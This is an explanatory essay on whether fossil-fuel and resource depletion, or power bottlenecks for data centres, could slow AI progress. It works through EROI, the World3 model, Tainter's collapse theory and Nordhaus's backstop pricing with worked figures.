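# Energy and resource limits, the next key invention, and the future of AI progress

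## The argument and the terms it uses

Industrial societies run mostly on coal, oil and natural gas, fuels that take millions of years to replace. Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the same energy system. AI models run in data centres, buildings full of computer chips that draw electricity day and night, and making the chips, buildings and power lines takes metals and fuel. Some writers have concluded from this that technological progress, including AI, will stall or even reverse unless someone invents a new source of energy in time. Others think that substitutes already exist and that the open question is how fast people can build them.

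The argument has no standard statement. People make it in forum posts, blogs and interviews, usually leaving some of the steps out. In full it has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Industrial society lives mainly on finite deposits of fuel and ore.
2. Economic growth draws these deposits down faster and faster, and because people extract the best ones first, the remainder costs more to get.
3. Earlier societies also ran into resource limits, and inventions lifted them.
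4. If the next such invention does not arrive before supply falls, growth stops.
5. The deposits go on shrinking after growth has stopped, so society eventually loses technologies it once had.
6. AI progress needs growing amounts of energy and materials.
7. Therefore, forecasts of rapid AI progress hold only if the next invention arrives in time.

### What the premises mean

A *stock* is a finite store that shrinks as people use it, such as an oil field. A *flow* renews itself but has a maximum rate. Using sunlight today leaves no less for tomorrow, but nobody can collect more in a day than falls that day. Premise 1 is hard to dispute as a description of the present. Evans and Nam (2026) report in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* that fossil fuels made up 86.2% of world energy supply in 2025, citing the annual review of the Energy Institute, a professional body.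 That percentage overstates how much anyone would have to replace, because roughly two-thirds of primary energy (the energy in fuel before conversion) escapes as waste heat. Transport takes in 105 units of energy, almost all of it oil, and only 20 go to moving people or goods.

Premise 2 also fits the recent record, except in electricity. Coal, oil and gas supplies all reached all-time highs in 2025, but fossil-fuel electricity generation fell by 0.2% that year, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), because new solar, wind and other low-carbon plants covered all the growth in demand.

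*Energy return on investment* (EROI) is the usual measure of how hard an energy source is to exploit. It is the energy the source delivers divided by the energy people spend to obtain it. At an EROI of 20, one unit in every 20 goes back into getting more energy. At an EROI of 2, half does, and at 1 nothing remains for other uses.

A *key invention* removes the resource limit that is constraining growth at the time, as coal-fired steam power and synthetic fertiliser did. A *backstop technology* is a substitute that can meet a need without practical limit once the scarce resource becomes expensive enough. Premise 4 rests on the unstated assumption that no backstop for fossil fuels exists yet. If solar panels with storage or nuclear reactors already qualify, society still needs to build factories and power lines, but it doesn't need another invention first.

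Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist who studies the collapse of complex societies, argues in an account from Utah State University that research problems get harder as the easy ones are solved, and that innovation itself depends on affordable energy. If he is right, an energy shortage would slow the search for inventions that could relieve it.

*Stagnation* means that technology and output per person stop growing but do not fall. *Technological regression* means that a society loses the ability to run technologies it once used and returns to simpler ones. Premise 4 ends in stagnation, and premise 5 adds the step to regression, which does not follow automatically. A stagnant society that lives on stocks must eventually shrink or change its energy source, but one that lives on flows and can maintain and replace its equipment could stay as it is indefinitely.

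Premise 6 uses several terms from AI. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. *Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that achieve the same performance with less compute. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a laboratory uses four times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold, while its electricity use rises at most fourfold, and by less if the newer chips use less power per operation. Researchers also track what models can do by their *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds at half of the tasks that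 take a skilled person two hours. Because capability can grow faster than electricity use, the fact that AI needs more power every year is not enough to determine how much progress a power limit would prevent.

### One gigawatt for a year

*Energy* is an amount, measured in joules or watt-hours. *Power* is the rate at which something uses or supplies energy, measured in watts. News reports usually give the size of a data centre in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) and national consumption in terawatt-hours (TWh, trillions of watt-hours), so comparing them requires converting one to the other. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

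World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). The share of our data centre is then

8.76 ÷ 28,600 ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

About 3,300 such data centres would use as much electricity as the world does now. Ember's figures imply a larger total, about 31,700 TWh, because they count all electricity generated, including some that never reaches customers, but this barely changes the result.

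The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all the world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, at 485 TWh in 2025. That is as much as 55 one-gigawatt sites would use at full load all year. The IEA projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of world electricity. The Energy Institute's figure for 2025 is much higher, at 788 TWh, so the exact number is uncertain. Electricity is only part of energy use. World energy supply from all sources exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, or about 167,000 TWh. The IEA's 485 TWh is 0.3% of that, and still under 1% after a generous allowance for the heat that power stations waste.

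### Two claims that people run together

People who say that AI will "run out of energy" may be making either of two arguments, which have little in common. One is that fuels and ores will become too costly, over decades to centuries, to sustain industrial society at its present level. The other is that AI companies want more electricity for their data centres by 2030 than anyone can deliver by then.

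A *bottleneck* slows growth until someone builds more supply. A *ceiling* is a limit that nobody can pass at any price under known physics. The data-centre version of the argument is about bottlenecks. The IEA lists grid connections, gas turbines, advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory (a component of AI chips) and capital among the current shortages, but does not list exhausted fuel deposits. The civilisational version is closer to a claim about a ceiling, although most people who hold it would say that fuel will become unaffordable long before it runs out.

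A five-year wait for a grid connection is not evidence of depletion, because the wait would be just as long if the ground held ten times as much gas. If the EROI of oil halved over the next forty years, the consequences for civilisation would be serious, but there would be almost no effect on a data centre opening in 2028. Likewise, clearing every connection queue by 2030 would not show whether industrial society can outlast its fossil fuels, and proving that sunlight could power civilisation for a million years would not increase the supply of transformers.

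High energy prices are weak evidence that fuel is running out or that data centres are queuing for power, because a supply disruption can also raise prices. In 2026, a conflict in the Middle East cut off the nearly 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas that normally leaves through the Strait of Hormuz, and gas prices in Asia and Europe rose to their highest since the energy crisis of 2022–2023.

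The two versions of the argument could eventually converge. The IEA projects that data-centre electricity demand will roughly double in five years. If it kept doubling at that pace, which nobody has forecast, data centres would use as much electricity in the mid-2050s as the whole world uses now. AI's demand, now a very small part of civilisation's energy problem, would then be a large part of it.

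### Who makes the argument

The plainest version of the question is on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI. In *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, a newcomer to the site asks whether energy decline could seriously delay or end AI development, and complains that AI forecasts tend to ignore oil. The newcomer points out that data centres need electricity to run, but that people also need oil to mine, process and ship what goes into them.

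The asker sorts opinion into three camps. The first believes civilisation will inevitably regress to a pre-industrial standard of living once high-EROI oil runs out. The second sees no need to worry, since oil companies do not care about EROI and predictions of peak oil have failed before. The third thinks an oil shortage may force society to simplify in some respects while it builds up renewables and nuclear power early. The asker does not know how likely the first camp is to be right, only that the probability is above zero.

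The main replier first points out that oil mostly powers vehicles and rarely generates electricity, so coal and gas are the better comparison for AI. The replier then compares human energy use, which is less than 20 terawatts, with natural energy flows: about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, 424 of wind and 47 of geothermal heat. The replier concludes from these numbers that the problem is trivially solvable in principle, but does not claim to know whether society will manage the change skilfully.

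I find the reply's case for the flows much stronger than its case for uranium. The replier estimates that, without breeder reactors (which get far more energy from the same uranium), extractable uranium could supply about 350,000 TWh of electricity. That would cover the world's present electricity use for only about twelve years. But the flow figures measure how much energy exists, not how much can be collected at a bearable cost. The replier concedes that a renewables-only grid would for now be unrealistically hard and expensive without plenty of hydropower or geothermal energy. The asker's point about oil in mining and shipping also still holds after the correction about electricity.

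Another commenter objects to the camps themselves. The word "inevitably" leaves no room for people who think regression likely but not certain, and oil companies obviously do care about EROI. Nobody in the thread offers a probability. Someone proposed a similar question, with a deadline of 2040, to the forecasting site Metaculus, but Metaculus' *What is the probability AGI development will be slowed or stopped* was still waiting for a moderator's approval and so had no forecast to report. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.)

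*The great energy descent (short version)* (2022) states the civilisational version far more confidently. It was posted on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The post puts the probability of an "energy descent", a lasting decline in available energy, at more than 85% within the next decades. It predicts that oil production will fall before 2040 and argues that alternatives will not fill the gap in time, because people make and transport them with fossil fuels, because they need metals that take ever more energy to mine, and because mines and nuclear plants each take around a decade to open.

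The writer considers three possible solutions: a much larger renewable system, greater efficiency, and "an entirely new energy system" such as fusion. The writer doubts that society can develop and deploy a new system fast enough. In some scenarios, the descent could prevent advanced AI from ever being built, which the writer counts as a possible benefit because it would lower the risk of human extinction.

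The writer disagrees with Dave Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global catastrophes. Denkenberger expects that once a solution is on the market, the enormous profits available in a shortage will lead companies to scale it up. The writer replies that energy prices can rise only so far before they cause a recession, at around 10% of GDP according to some studies, and that this limits what anyone can invest. Much of the civilisational version of the argument depends on which of them is right. The writer also suggests, more tentatively, that oil production might never regain its level of November 2018. This now looks wrong, since annual oil supply set a record in 2025. The prediction of a decline before 2040 remains untested.

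People can accept that energy is the next limit without being pessimistic. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) calls energy the next key resource, but says it is very likely that more power will be available per person when world population peaks, at around 10.5 billion, than is available now. *The Ball Comes to Rest* (2025), by a former astrophysicist, is pessimistic, but acknowledges the most obvious objection, that anyone who said the same thing in the last 10,000 years would have been wrong so far. It calls the logic of this objection valid but unpersuasive.

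### Altman's breakthrough

The best-known remark on the subject came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Speaking about AI's energy needs at a Bloomberg event in Davos on 16 January 2024, he said, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough." *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is funding a green-energy moonshot* (Sloan, 2024) reports that he went on to ask for fusion or "radically cheaper solar [power] plus storage, or something at massive scale". *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (Reuters, 2024) quotes him as adding that the need "motivates us to go invest more in fusion".

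Altman was talking about how much energy AI would consume, not about fuels running out, though his claim sounds similar to premise 4. He also had a financial interest in energy technology. He had invested $375 million in the fusion company Helion in 2021. At the time of his remark he also held a stake in Oklo, a nuclear fission company, and he soon acquired one in Exowatt, a solar start-up.

Altman's later remarks focus less on invention. In September 2025 he defended OpenAI's building programme by saying "This is what it takes to deliver AI", and Fortune (2025) described nuclear power as his favourite energy source. The same article quoted a researcher, Chien, who thought that less than a gigawatt of new nuclear power could reach the grid before 2030. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman said that the world needed to move "toward nuclear, or wind, or solar [energy] very quickly",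 as Fortune (2026) reported. All three are already for sale, and in two years his public emphasis had moved from a missing key invention to a bottleneck, the speed of construction.

### Where each premise comes under test

| Later part | What it tests |
|---|---|
| How resource depletion could push a society back to simpler technology | Premises 1, 2 and 5: the decline of stocks, and the step from decline to regression |
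| Models in which the next invention has to arrive in time | Premise 4: whether growth has a deadline |
| Past shortages, the inventions that ended them, and the rising cost of invention | Premise 3, and how far the past is a guide to the next invention |
| Whether a society that fell back could industrialise again | Premise 5: whether regression would last |
| Whether a replacement for fossil fuels already exists | The assumption behind premise 4 that there is no backstop yet |
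| How AI turns electricity into capability, and how far efficiency can go | Premise 6: how much energy AI progress needs |
| Whether power, chips and materials can be supplied fast enough to 2030 | Premise 6 in the data-centre version |
| What a slowdown in computing growth would do to AI forecasts | The conclusion, 7 |
| Whether AI could supply the next invention, and how long growth could then last | Premise 4, with AI as a possible inventor |
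| What the evidence supports | The argument as a whole, in both versions |

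## How resource depletion could push a society back to simpler technology

Premises 1, 2 and 5 together imply that a society can lose technology it already has through resource depletion. As the best deposits run out, extraction takes more energy, leaving less for farms, factories, hospitals and research. If the decline continues long enough, the society can no longer maintain its most complex systems, such as power grids and chip factories.

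*The great energy descent (short version)* describes how shortages of energy and metal can worsen each other. Mining takes energy, and wells, turbines and solar panels need metal, so an energy shortage would reduce the supply of metal, which would further limit the supply of energy. Food is the most worrying case because it depends so heavily on fossil fuels. American food production uses about ten calories of fossil fuel for each calorie of food, and the writer estimates that fertiliser made with natural gas keeps about four billion people alive.

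### Net energy and the cliff

Society can use only the energy that remains after the energy industry has taken what it needs. If a source delivers *E* units, getting them costs *E* ÷ EROI, so

net share = 1 − 1/EROI.

| EROI | Share spent on getting energy | Net share | Extraction needed for 100 units of net energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 125 |
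| 2 | 50% | 50% | 200 |

The net share of energy left for the rest of society falls slowly at first because the energy industry's own share starts small. Each halving of EROI doubles the industry's share. A fall from 20 to 10 raises it from 5% to 10%, which most users would barely notice, but a fall from 4 to 2 raises it from 25% to 50% and removes a third of the net energy. Researchers call this curve the *net energy cliff*. Depletion also speeds up at low EROI, because people must extract more to keep the same net supply. When EROI drops from 5 to 2, they must extract 60% more.

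It is uncertain how low EROI can go before a modern society is in trouble. Most published minimums are between 3 and 10, according to Murphy, Raugei and colleagues (2022) in *Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers*. They are wary of any single threshold, because a society that wastes less of its energy can manage with a lower EROI.

### Current estimates, and why they disagree

Brockway, Owen and Brand-Correa (2019) point out in *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels* that published ratios of energy returned to energy invested are typically above 25 for oil, coal and gas. Solar power looks poor by comparison, but the fossil fuel ratios are measured at the mine or well, before crude oil is refined into fuel a car can use.

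Murphy and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how refining and transport narrow the gap between fuels. Two fuels each deliver 100 units of energy. Extraction takes one unit for the first and four for the second, so their energy returns on investment (EROIs) at the well are 100 and 25. If refining and transport take another nine units for each fuel, the EROIs on delivery are 10 and 7.7, and the first fuel's advantage shrinks from a factor of 4 to 1.3. With actual average energy use for refining and transport, even crude oil with an EROI of 1,000 at the well could not exceed 8.7 at the pump. The EROI of shale gas falls from 83 at the well to 5.2 on delivery.

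Fuel also loses energy as waste heat when people use it. *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2024) extended the calculation to the heat, motion and light that people get from fuel. In the table below, the delivery figures for oil and coal come from Murphy and colleagues. The rest come from Aramendia and colleagues, who took medians of published estimates for solar and wind.

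| Source | EROI on delivery | EROI after conversion to heat, motion or light |
|---|---|---|
| Oil products | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Coal | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Natural gas | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| Average fossil mix | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Solar panels | 11.4 | no estimate |
| Wind | 23.6 | no estimate |

Several other factors affect EROI figures. In a grid that runs on coal and gas, one unit of electricity can replace about three units of fuel, so some researchers scale up the output of solar and wind plants accordingly. A plant with an unadjusted EROI of 4 then has an adjusted EROI of 13, but in a grid with few thermal plants the adjusted figure would be less than 6. A solar farm takes nearly all its energy investment during construction, so its EROI appears very low in the first year and very high in the second, and only its lifetime EROI is comparable with that of a gas field. Location also matters, because a panel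 in Chile can receive more than twice as much sunlight as one in Germany.

The dispute over storage is harder to settle because batteries serve the whole grid, not one type of plant. Aramendia and colleagues counted all of the storage against solar and wind, using eight scenarios for Europe and the United States in which 7% to 30% of solar and wind output goes through storage. They calculated that renewable electricity needs an EROI of only about 4.6 to match the useful energy from the average fossil mix, since electric devices waste less. Solar and wind stayed above that level in every scenario.

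The result is less favourable for some individual uses. Solar with storage did not always beat coal or gas alone. For low-temperature heating, the break-even EROI is 14.3, above the solar median, though heat pumps would change this considerably. The comparison is also biased in both directions, because the fossil figures leave out the energy used to build rigs and refineries, and the solar and wind figures probably miss some energy use in their supply chains.

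The trend weakens the depletion argument more than any single estimate does. Between 1971 and 2020, the average EROI of delivered fossil fuels fell from 9.6 to 8.5, which lowers the net share from about 90% to 88%. Over the same years, the EROI after conversion rose from 2.9 to 3.5, because engines, heaters and power stations improved faster than the deposits deteriorated. Gas was an exception, falling from 14.3 to 9.5. If the delivered average kept falling at the same pace, it would take about 150 years to reach 5. Deposits may not deteriorate evenly, so this isn't a forecast, but the world has so far stayed well above the EROI levels at which net energy drops steeply.

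*Peak oil and the low-carbon energy transition* (2021) estimates that producing oil liquids takes 15.5% of the energy they contain, an energy return on investment (EROI) of about 6.5. For this reason, it questions whether a fast global move away from fossil fuels is feasible.

The move takes energy up front. If a solar fleet grows by a fraction *g* each year and a panel takes *T* years to generate as much energy as was used to make it (its energy payback time), building new panels uses about *g* × *T* of the fleet's output. At 25% growth and a payback time of one year, expansion uses a quarter of the output. At 3.1 years, the longest payback time that Aramendia and colleagues derive from the literature, it uses more than three-quarters. They accept that net energy could fall temporarily during a rapid build-out. That fall would be much harder to bear for a society that started late, when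 its fossil supply was already declining.

### Complexity and its upkeep

Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) gives the best-known explanation of why a shrinking energy supply would make a society simpler as well as poorer. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid, substantial loss of social and political complexity. By complexity he means the number of specialised roles and institutions and the arrangements that hold them together.

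In Tainter's account, societies become complex by solving problems. A kingdom with hostile neighbours sets up a standing army, then needs taxes to pay it, then officials to collect the taxes and keep the records. Each step helps, but each adds people whom someone else has to feed. Early solutions tend to take few resources and be very useful. Later ones take more and achieve less, until most of the surplus goes into keeping the existing system running and little remains for the next drought or invasion. At that point many people gain nothing from the system and stop supporting it, which is why Tainter sees collapse as partly a way to economize.

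Rome is his main example. While the empire was expanding, captured treasure paid for further conquest. Once expansion stopped, Rome had to live on each year's harvest but still had to pay for its garrisons and administration. Emperors made up the difference by putting less silver in the coins, which were only a few per cent silver by the late 260s. Later emperors restored order with a larger army and bureaucracy, which required heavier taxes on the peasants who produced the food. The western half of the empire fell in the fifth century.

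EROI measures one pressure on a society, the shrinking surplus caused by depletion. Tainter's theory adds a second, which is that solving problems takes more and more resources. The theory's weakness is that there is no agreed unit for complexity or its benefits, so the point of diminishing returns is much easier to identify in Rome than in a present-day society. A smaller surplus also does not always lead to collapse. Tainter discusses the Byzantine Empire, which lost its richest provinces in the seventh century and survived by deliberately simplifying its army and administration.

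### The World3 model

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, included resource depletion in a computer model of the world. The model, World3, tracks population, industrial capital (machines and factories), farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Two feedbacks drive growth: more people have more children, and more capital produces more output, part of which becomes new capital. Finite land, finite resources and damage from pollution work against this growth.

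The downturn happens because a larger share of industrial capital has to go into extraction as resources run low, which leaves less to produce everything else, including replacement machines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that capital outside extraction produces a third of its own value each year, that society reinvests a quarter of this output, and that 5% of all capital wears out annually. With 5% of capital in extraction, total capital grows by about 3% a year. With 40% in extraction, new investment only just replaces what wears out, and growth stops. With 50%, capital shrinks by nearly 1% a year, while the economy still needs resources from a worsening deposit.

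In the World3 model, society overshoots its limits because the forces that slow growth act late. A larger generation takes 15 to 30 years to have children of its own, and pollution takes years to cause harm. By the time scarcity is serious, there are more people and factories than the remaining resources can support. Industrial output then falls, farms get less investment, food runs short and the death rate rises.

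*The Limits to Growth* presents twelve scenarios and states explicitly that none is a prediction. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* compares four of them, taken from the 2004 version of the model, with data available in 2019. The last column of the table gives the number of variables for which each scenario was closest to the data.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome in World3 | Closest fits |
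|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse, as technology becomes costly | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, with smaller families and limits on industrial output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

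### Testing World3 against data

Herrington used ten variables, including food per person, industrial output and pollution. A scenario counted as a closest fit only if its values and rates of change were both within set margins of the data. Ties counted for every scenario involved, so the column adds up to more than ten. Growth ends within a decade or so in both of the two best-fitting scenarios, but only one ends in collapse. Earlier comparisons by Graham Turner favoured the original business-as-usual scenario.

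The four scenarios hardly diverge before 2020, so the data mostly confirm that World3 reproduces the growth of the late twentieth century. These scores cannot show that a decline is coming, and a model in which growth continued might have fitted just as well. The resource data could not separate the first two scenarios at all, even though the size of the resource stock is what distinguishes them.

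Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model itself. They had a program vary 35 of its parameters one at a time, keep the change that most reduced the gap between the model and the last 50 years of data, and repeat. The overall error fell by 18%, from 0.332 in the business-as-usual run to 0.272. The recalibrated model still shows a collapse caused by resource depletion, which occurs between 2024 and 2030.

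There are good reasons not to rely on that date. The overall fit improved largely because of industrial output and pollution, while the fit for food, resources and human welfare is worse than in the original scenario. One of the fitted values puts the share of people in the labour force at 102%, which is impossible. More seriously, the estimate of the resource stock depended on where the search began. A search that started from the original stock settled slightly below it, while one that started from double that stock settled 30% above the original, with a slightly smaller error. The data therefore do not establish the size of the stock, which determines when depletion starts to have an effect.

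Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the curves after it mean little, because a society in crisis would reorganise itself in ways the model leaves out, but the blog post *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* presents their work as a tool for predicting the date of collapse. Nebel and colleagues also point to real changes that might be early signs of decline, including a fall in human welfare from 2019 and a rise in the death rate in 2020. Covid-19 is a more obvious explanation, and they acknowledge that World3 cannot reproduce such shocks. Fossil-fuel supplies reached a record in 2025, which is inside the predicted window, and that window has four years left.

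### Prices, substitutes and shale

World3 has no prices, which the economists Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen considered a basic flaw as early as 1972 and 1973. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less of it, producers look for more, and inventors have a reason to find a replacement.

Defenders reply that real prices leave out much of the cost. Herrington cites an estimate that subsidies to fossil fuels, including the damage that buyers do not pay for, amount to 6.4% of world GDP. This is a better argument about pollution than about depletion, because the owner of an oil field has a reason to save oil until it is more expensive, but nobody owns the atmosphere. Defenders also point out that the comprehensive-technology scenario already assumes progress of 4% a year, and output still declines because the technology becomes expensive. That decline is moderate, however,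 and the argument for regression depends on a much worse one.

A high enough price can make a poor oil field profitable, but it can't make a source with an EROI below 1 supply net energy. Substitution solves the problem only if the new source has a better energy return, which drilling in ever worse fields doesn't provide.

World3 cannot represent such a source properly. It puts all non-renewable fuels and metals into a single stock and has no flow of sunlight or wind to replace fuel. A switch from coal to solar power can appear only as slower use of the same stock. Burning coal destroys it as a fuel, but the copper in an old cable can be reused. This weakens the usual defence of the single stock, which is that panels, turbines and batteries also need finite metals. *The great energy descent (short version)* notes that recycling never recovers all of the metal. Some new mining would therefore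 have to continue, but at a lower rate than if every cable used fresh ore. World3's structure doesn't settle whether renewables and nuclear power can grow fast enough to replace fossil fuels.

The depletion argument has already been tested once, with oil. In 1998 the petroleum experts Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère forecast that output of conventional oil would begin to fall within about ten years. Output from conventional fields flattened in the 2000s, but American companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. US crude production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024, and the expected global shortage did not come.

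Those who still take peak oil seriously say that shale changed the kind of oil being produced but not the long-term trend. *Peak oil and the low-carbon energy transition* accepts that the world avoided shortages, but argues that the earlier debate paid too little attention to the lower quality of the new sources. This is a fair point about net energy, but it abandons the prediction that made peak oil famous. The industry magazine JPT reports that the idea of a resource-driven peak regained support after 2020, when analysts doubted that shale producers could recover from that year's slump in demand. The record supply of 2025 has not borne out those doubts.

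The next peak in oil output may also be harder to interpret. Since the mid-2010s, some analysts have expected output to fall because electric cars and climate policy reduce demand. On a chart of production, that decline would look the same as one caused by depletion, but prices would tend to fall with demand, whereas depletion should raise them.

### From higher prices to lost technology

A lower EROI is not enough by itself to cause regression. If the average for fossil fuels fell from 8.5 to 3 over thirty years while gross extraction stayed the same, net energy would drop by about a quarter. That would be a severe loss, but many countries have run modern technology on far less energy per person than the richest ones use. If gross extraction also fell by 2% a year, net energy would drop by almost 60%. The volume of fuel matters more than its EROI until EROI is very low, so depletion would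 push a society back to simpler technology only if people were unable to extract more fuel, not merely if each barrel took more energy to extract.

Depletion would push a society back to simpler technology only if substitutes and efficiency also failed to make up the lost energy. Over the past half-century, better engines and heaters more than offset the decline in fossil EROI. If published estimates for solar and wind are roughly right, a completed switch to them would not leave society with less useful energy. The depletion argument is stronger for the transition years, when a late and hurried build-out could compete with all other uses of energy.

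A shortage pushes a society back to simpler technology only if the cuts fall on maintenance. People who face high energy prices normally give up the uses of energy they value least, and a country that flew less but kept its power grid in repair would be poorer without losing any technology. Regression becomes likely if the shortage is too sudden for such choices, or if governments and companies protect consumption and let equipment decay. Highly specialised industries are the most exposed. A chip factory needs suppliers in many countries and a market big enough to pay for all of them, so it could close while plenty of energy remained for simpler things.

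Finally, the loss has to last longer than the shortage. A factory that shuts for two years can usually reopen, but after thirty years its machines have rusted, its suppliers have gone and the people who knew how to run it have retired. Even with a new supply of energy, reopening it would mean repeating much of the original work of building the industry.

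## Models in which the next invention has to arrive in time

Premise 4 describes a race between a shrinking supply and the invention that would replace it. Economists have modelled this race since the 1970s, usually with one finite resource and one substitute, and in their models the race ends once the substitute is in use. In a model by a group of researchers who study cities, a growing society instead needs one invention after another, and has less time for each than for the one before.

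### Nordhaus's backstop

The term "backstop technology" comes from *The Allocation of Energy Resources* (1973), by the economist William Nordhaus. A backstop may be far more expensive than present technology, but it has to exist, because a plan for using up oil makes sense only if something can replace it. Without a backstop, Nordhaus's planning problem has no solution, energy prices are infinite, and humanity goes extinct when the resources run out.

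His simplest example has free oil that will last *T* years at the present rate of use, and nuclear electricity that costs *B* per unit and never runs out. An owner who expects the price of oil to rise more slowly than the interest rate *r* would do better to sell now and bank the money. One who expects it to rise faster would leave the oil in the ground. The price must therefore rise at exactly the interest rate until it reaches *B* on the day the oil runs out, which gives

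price today = *B* × e^(−*rT*).

If nuclear electricity costs $100 per unit, the interest rate is 5% and the oil will last 46 years, the oil for one unit is worth about $10 today. If explorers then double the known stock, that value falls to about $1.

The same formula implies that market prices give little warning of scarcity. Real oil takes money to extract, and the part of the price that reflects scarcity, which Nordhaus calls the *royalty*, can be small for a long time. If the royalty starts at 5% of the price and the interest rate is 10%, the price rises by 8% in the first decade, 19% in the second, 41% in the third and 76% in the fourth. A company that built its factories expecting the trend of the first two decades to continue would be in serious trouble by the fourth.

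Nordhaus then calculated the cheapest way to supply the non-Communist world with energy for two centuries. In his solution, the world used petroleum and natural gas first, then coal and shale oil. By 2120 the fossil fuels were gone and everything ran on electricity and hydrogen from breeder reactors. He estimated that resources for petrol cars would last perhaps seventy years, and that breeder reactors could power electric cars for about 100 million years.

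To see how much depended on future technology, Nordhaus made every process that was still speculative or in development a hundred times more expensive. The price of refined petroleum rose by less than 10%. When he did the same to processes that existed only as pilot plants, including the breeder reactor, the price of petrol rose to 231% of its original level, which was still below the actual price at the time. One reason the increases weren't larger is that, at an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar needed in a hundred years is worth less than a hundredth of a cent today. Cheap oil is weak evidence that a substitute will arrive in time, because in this model oil would be nearly as cheap if the distant substitutes were far too expensive to use.

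Nordhaus doubted that real markets would do even this well. Nobody can buy oil today for delivery in fifty years, or insure against the failure of a reactor programme, and few investors check whether the future prices they expect are consistent with the amount of fuel in the ground.

Verbruggen's *Backstop technology* calls the concept of a backstop inspiring but Nordhaus's choice of nuclear power unfounded. Nordhaus left out solar power because it needed perhaps a hundred times as much capital as a conventional plant. Breeder reactors still produce almost no electricity, while solar power is expanding fast, so an economist who asked in 1973 whether the breeder would arrive in time would have been tracking the wrong invention.

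### An invention that may not come

In Nordhaus's plan, the dates are known in advance. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal dropped this assumption in *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* (1974), where a substitute may arrive at any moment or not for a very long time. A simplified version of their problem shows the effect of this uncertainty.

Suppose that a society lives entirely on a stock *S*₀ and uses an amount *c* each year. Its welfare in a year is the logarithm of *c*, so doubling consumption always adds the same amount of welfare, and consuming nothing would be infinitely bad. It discounts future welfare at a rate *ρ* a year, its impatience. Seen from today, an extra unit used in year *t* adds

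e^(−*ρt*) ÷ *c*(*t*).

In the best plan this is the same for every year, since otherwise the society could gain by moving a unit from one year to another. Consumption must therefore shrink at the rate *ρ*. Total use over all time is *c*(0) ÷ *ρ*, and setting this equal to the stock gives *c*(0) = *ρS*₀. The same reasoning applies at every later date, so the society always uses a share *ρ* of what is left.

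Now add an invention that has a constant chance *λ* of arriving each year and makes the old stock worthless when it does. Oil left in the ground at that moment has been saved for nothing. A unit saved for year *t* is useful only if the invention has not arrived by then, which has probability e^(−*λt*), so its value today becomes

e^(−*ρt*) × e^(−*λt*) ÷ *c*(*t*) = e^(−(*ρ* + *λ*)*t*) ÷ *c*(*t*).

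This is the earlier problem with *ρ* + *λ* in place of *ρ*. The chance of a rescue has the same effect as extra impatience, so the share of the stock used each year rises from *ρ* to *ρ* + *λ*.

With *ρ* at 2% and *λ* at 3%, the society uses 5% of the remaining stock each year. The invention takes 33 years on average, but it can take much longer.

| Years without the invention | Chance of waiting this long | Stock left if society counted on the invention | Stock left if it did not |
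|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% | 82% |
| 25 | 47% | 29% | 61% |
| 50 | 22% | 8% | 37% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.7% | 14% |

Using the stock faster is this society's best policy given the odds, and for about the first thirty years people consume more than they would have under the cautious plan. But in 22% of cases the invention still hasn't arrived after fifty years, and both the stock and consumption have fallen to 8% of their original levels.

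A wrong estimate of *λ* makes this worse. If the society plans for a 3% chance and the invention is in fact impossible, the loss of welfare is equivalent to giving up 44% of consumption every year. The opposite error is smaller but still serious. If the chance really is 3% and the society ignores it, the society saves fuel that nobody will need, and the loss is equivalent to giving up 27% of consumption in each year before the invention arrives.

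The example also shows that much of premise 4 follows from the assumptions. A society that lives only on a finite stock gets poorer every year, whether or not it expects help. Dasgupta and Heal's full model also includes capital, and Robert Solow showed in the same year that, under favourable conditions, a society can keep consumption constant forever as the resource dwindles by accumulating enough machines and buildings. One of these conditions is that capital can replace the resource almost without limit. This is doubtful for energy because, as Nordhaus points out, people cannot heat houses or produce aluminium without it.

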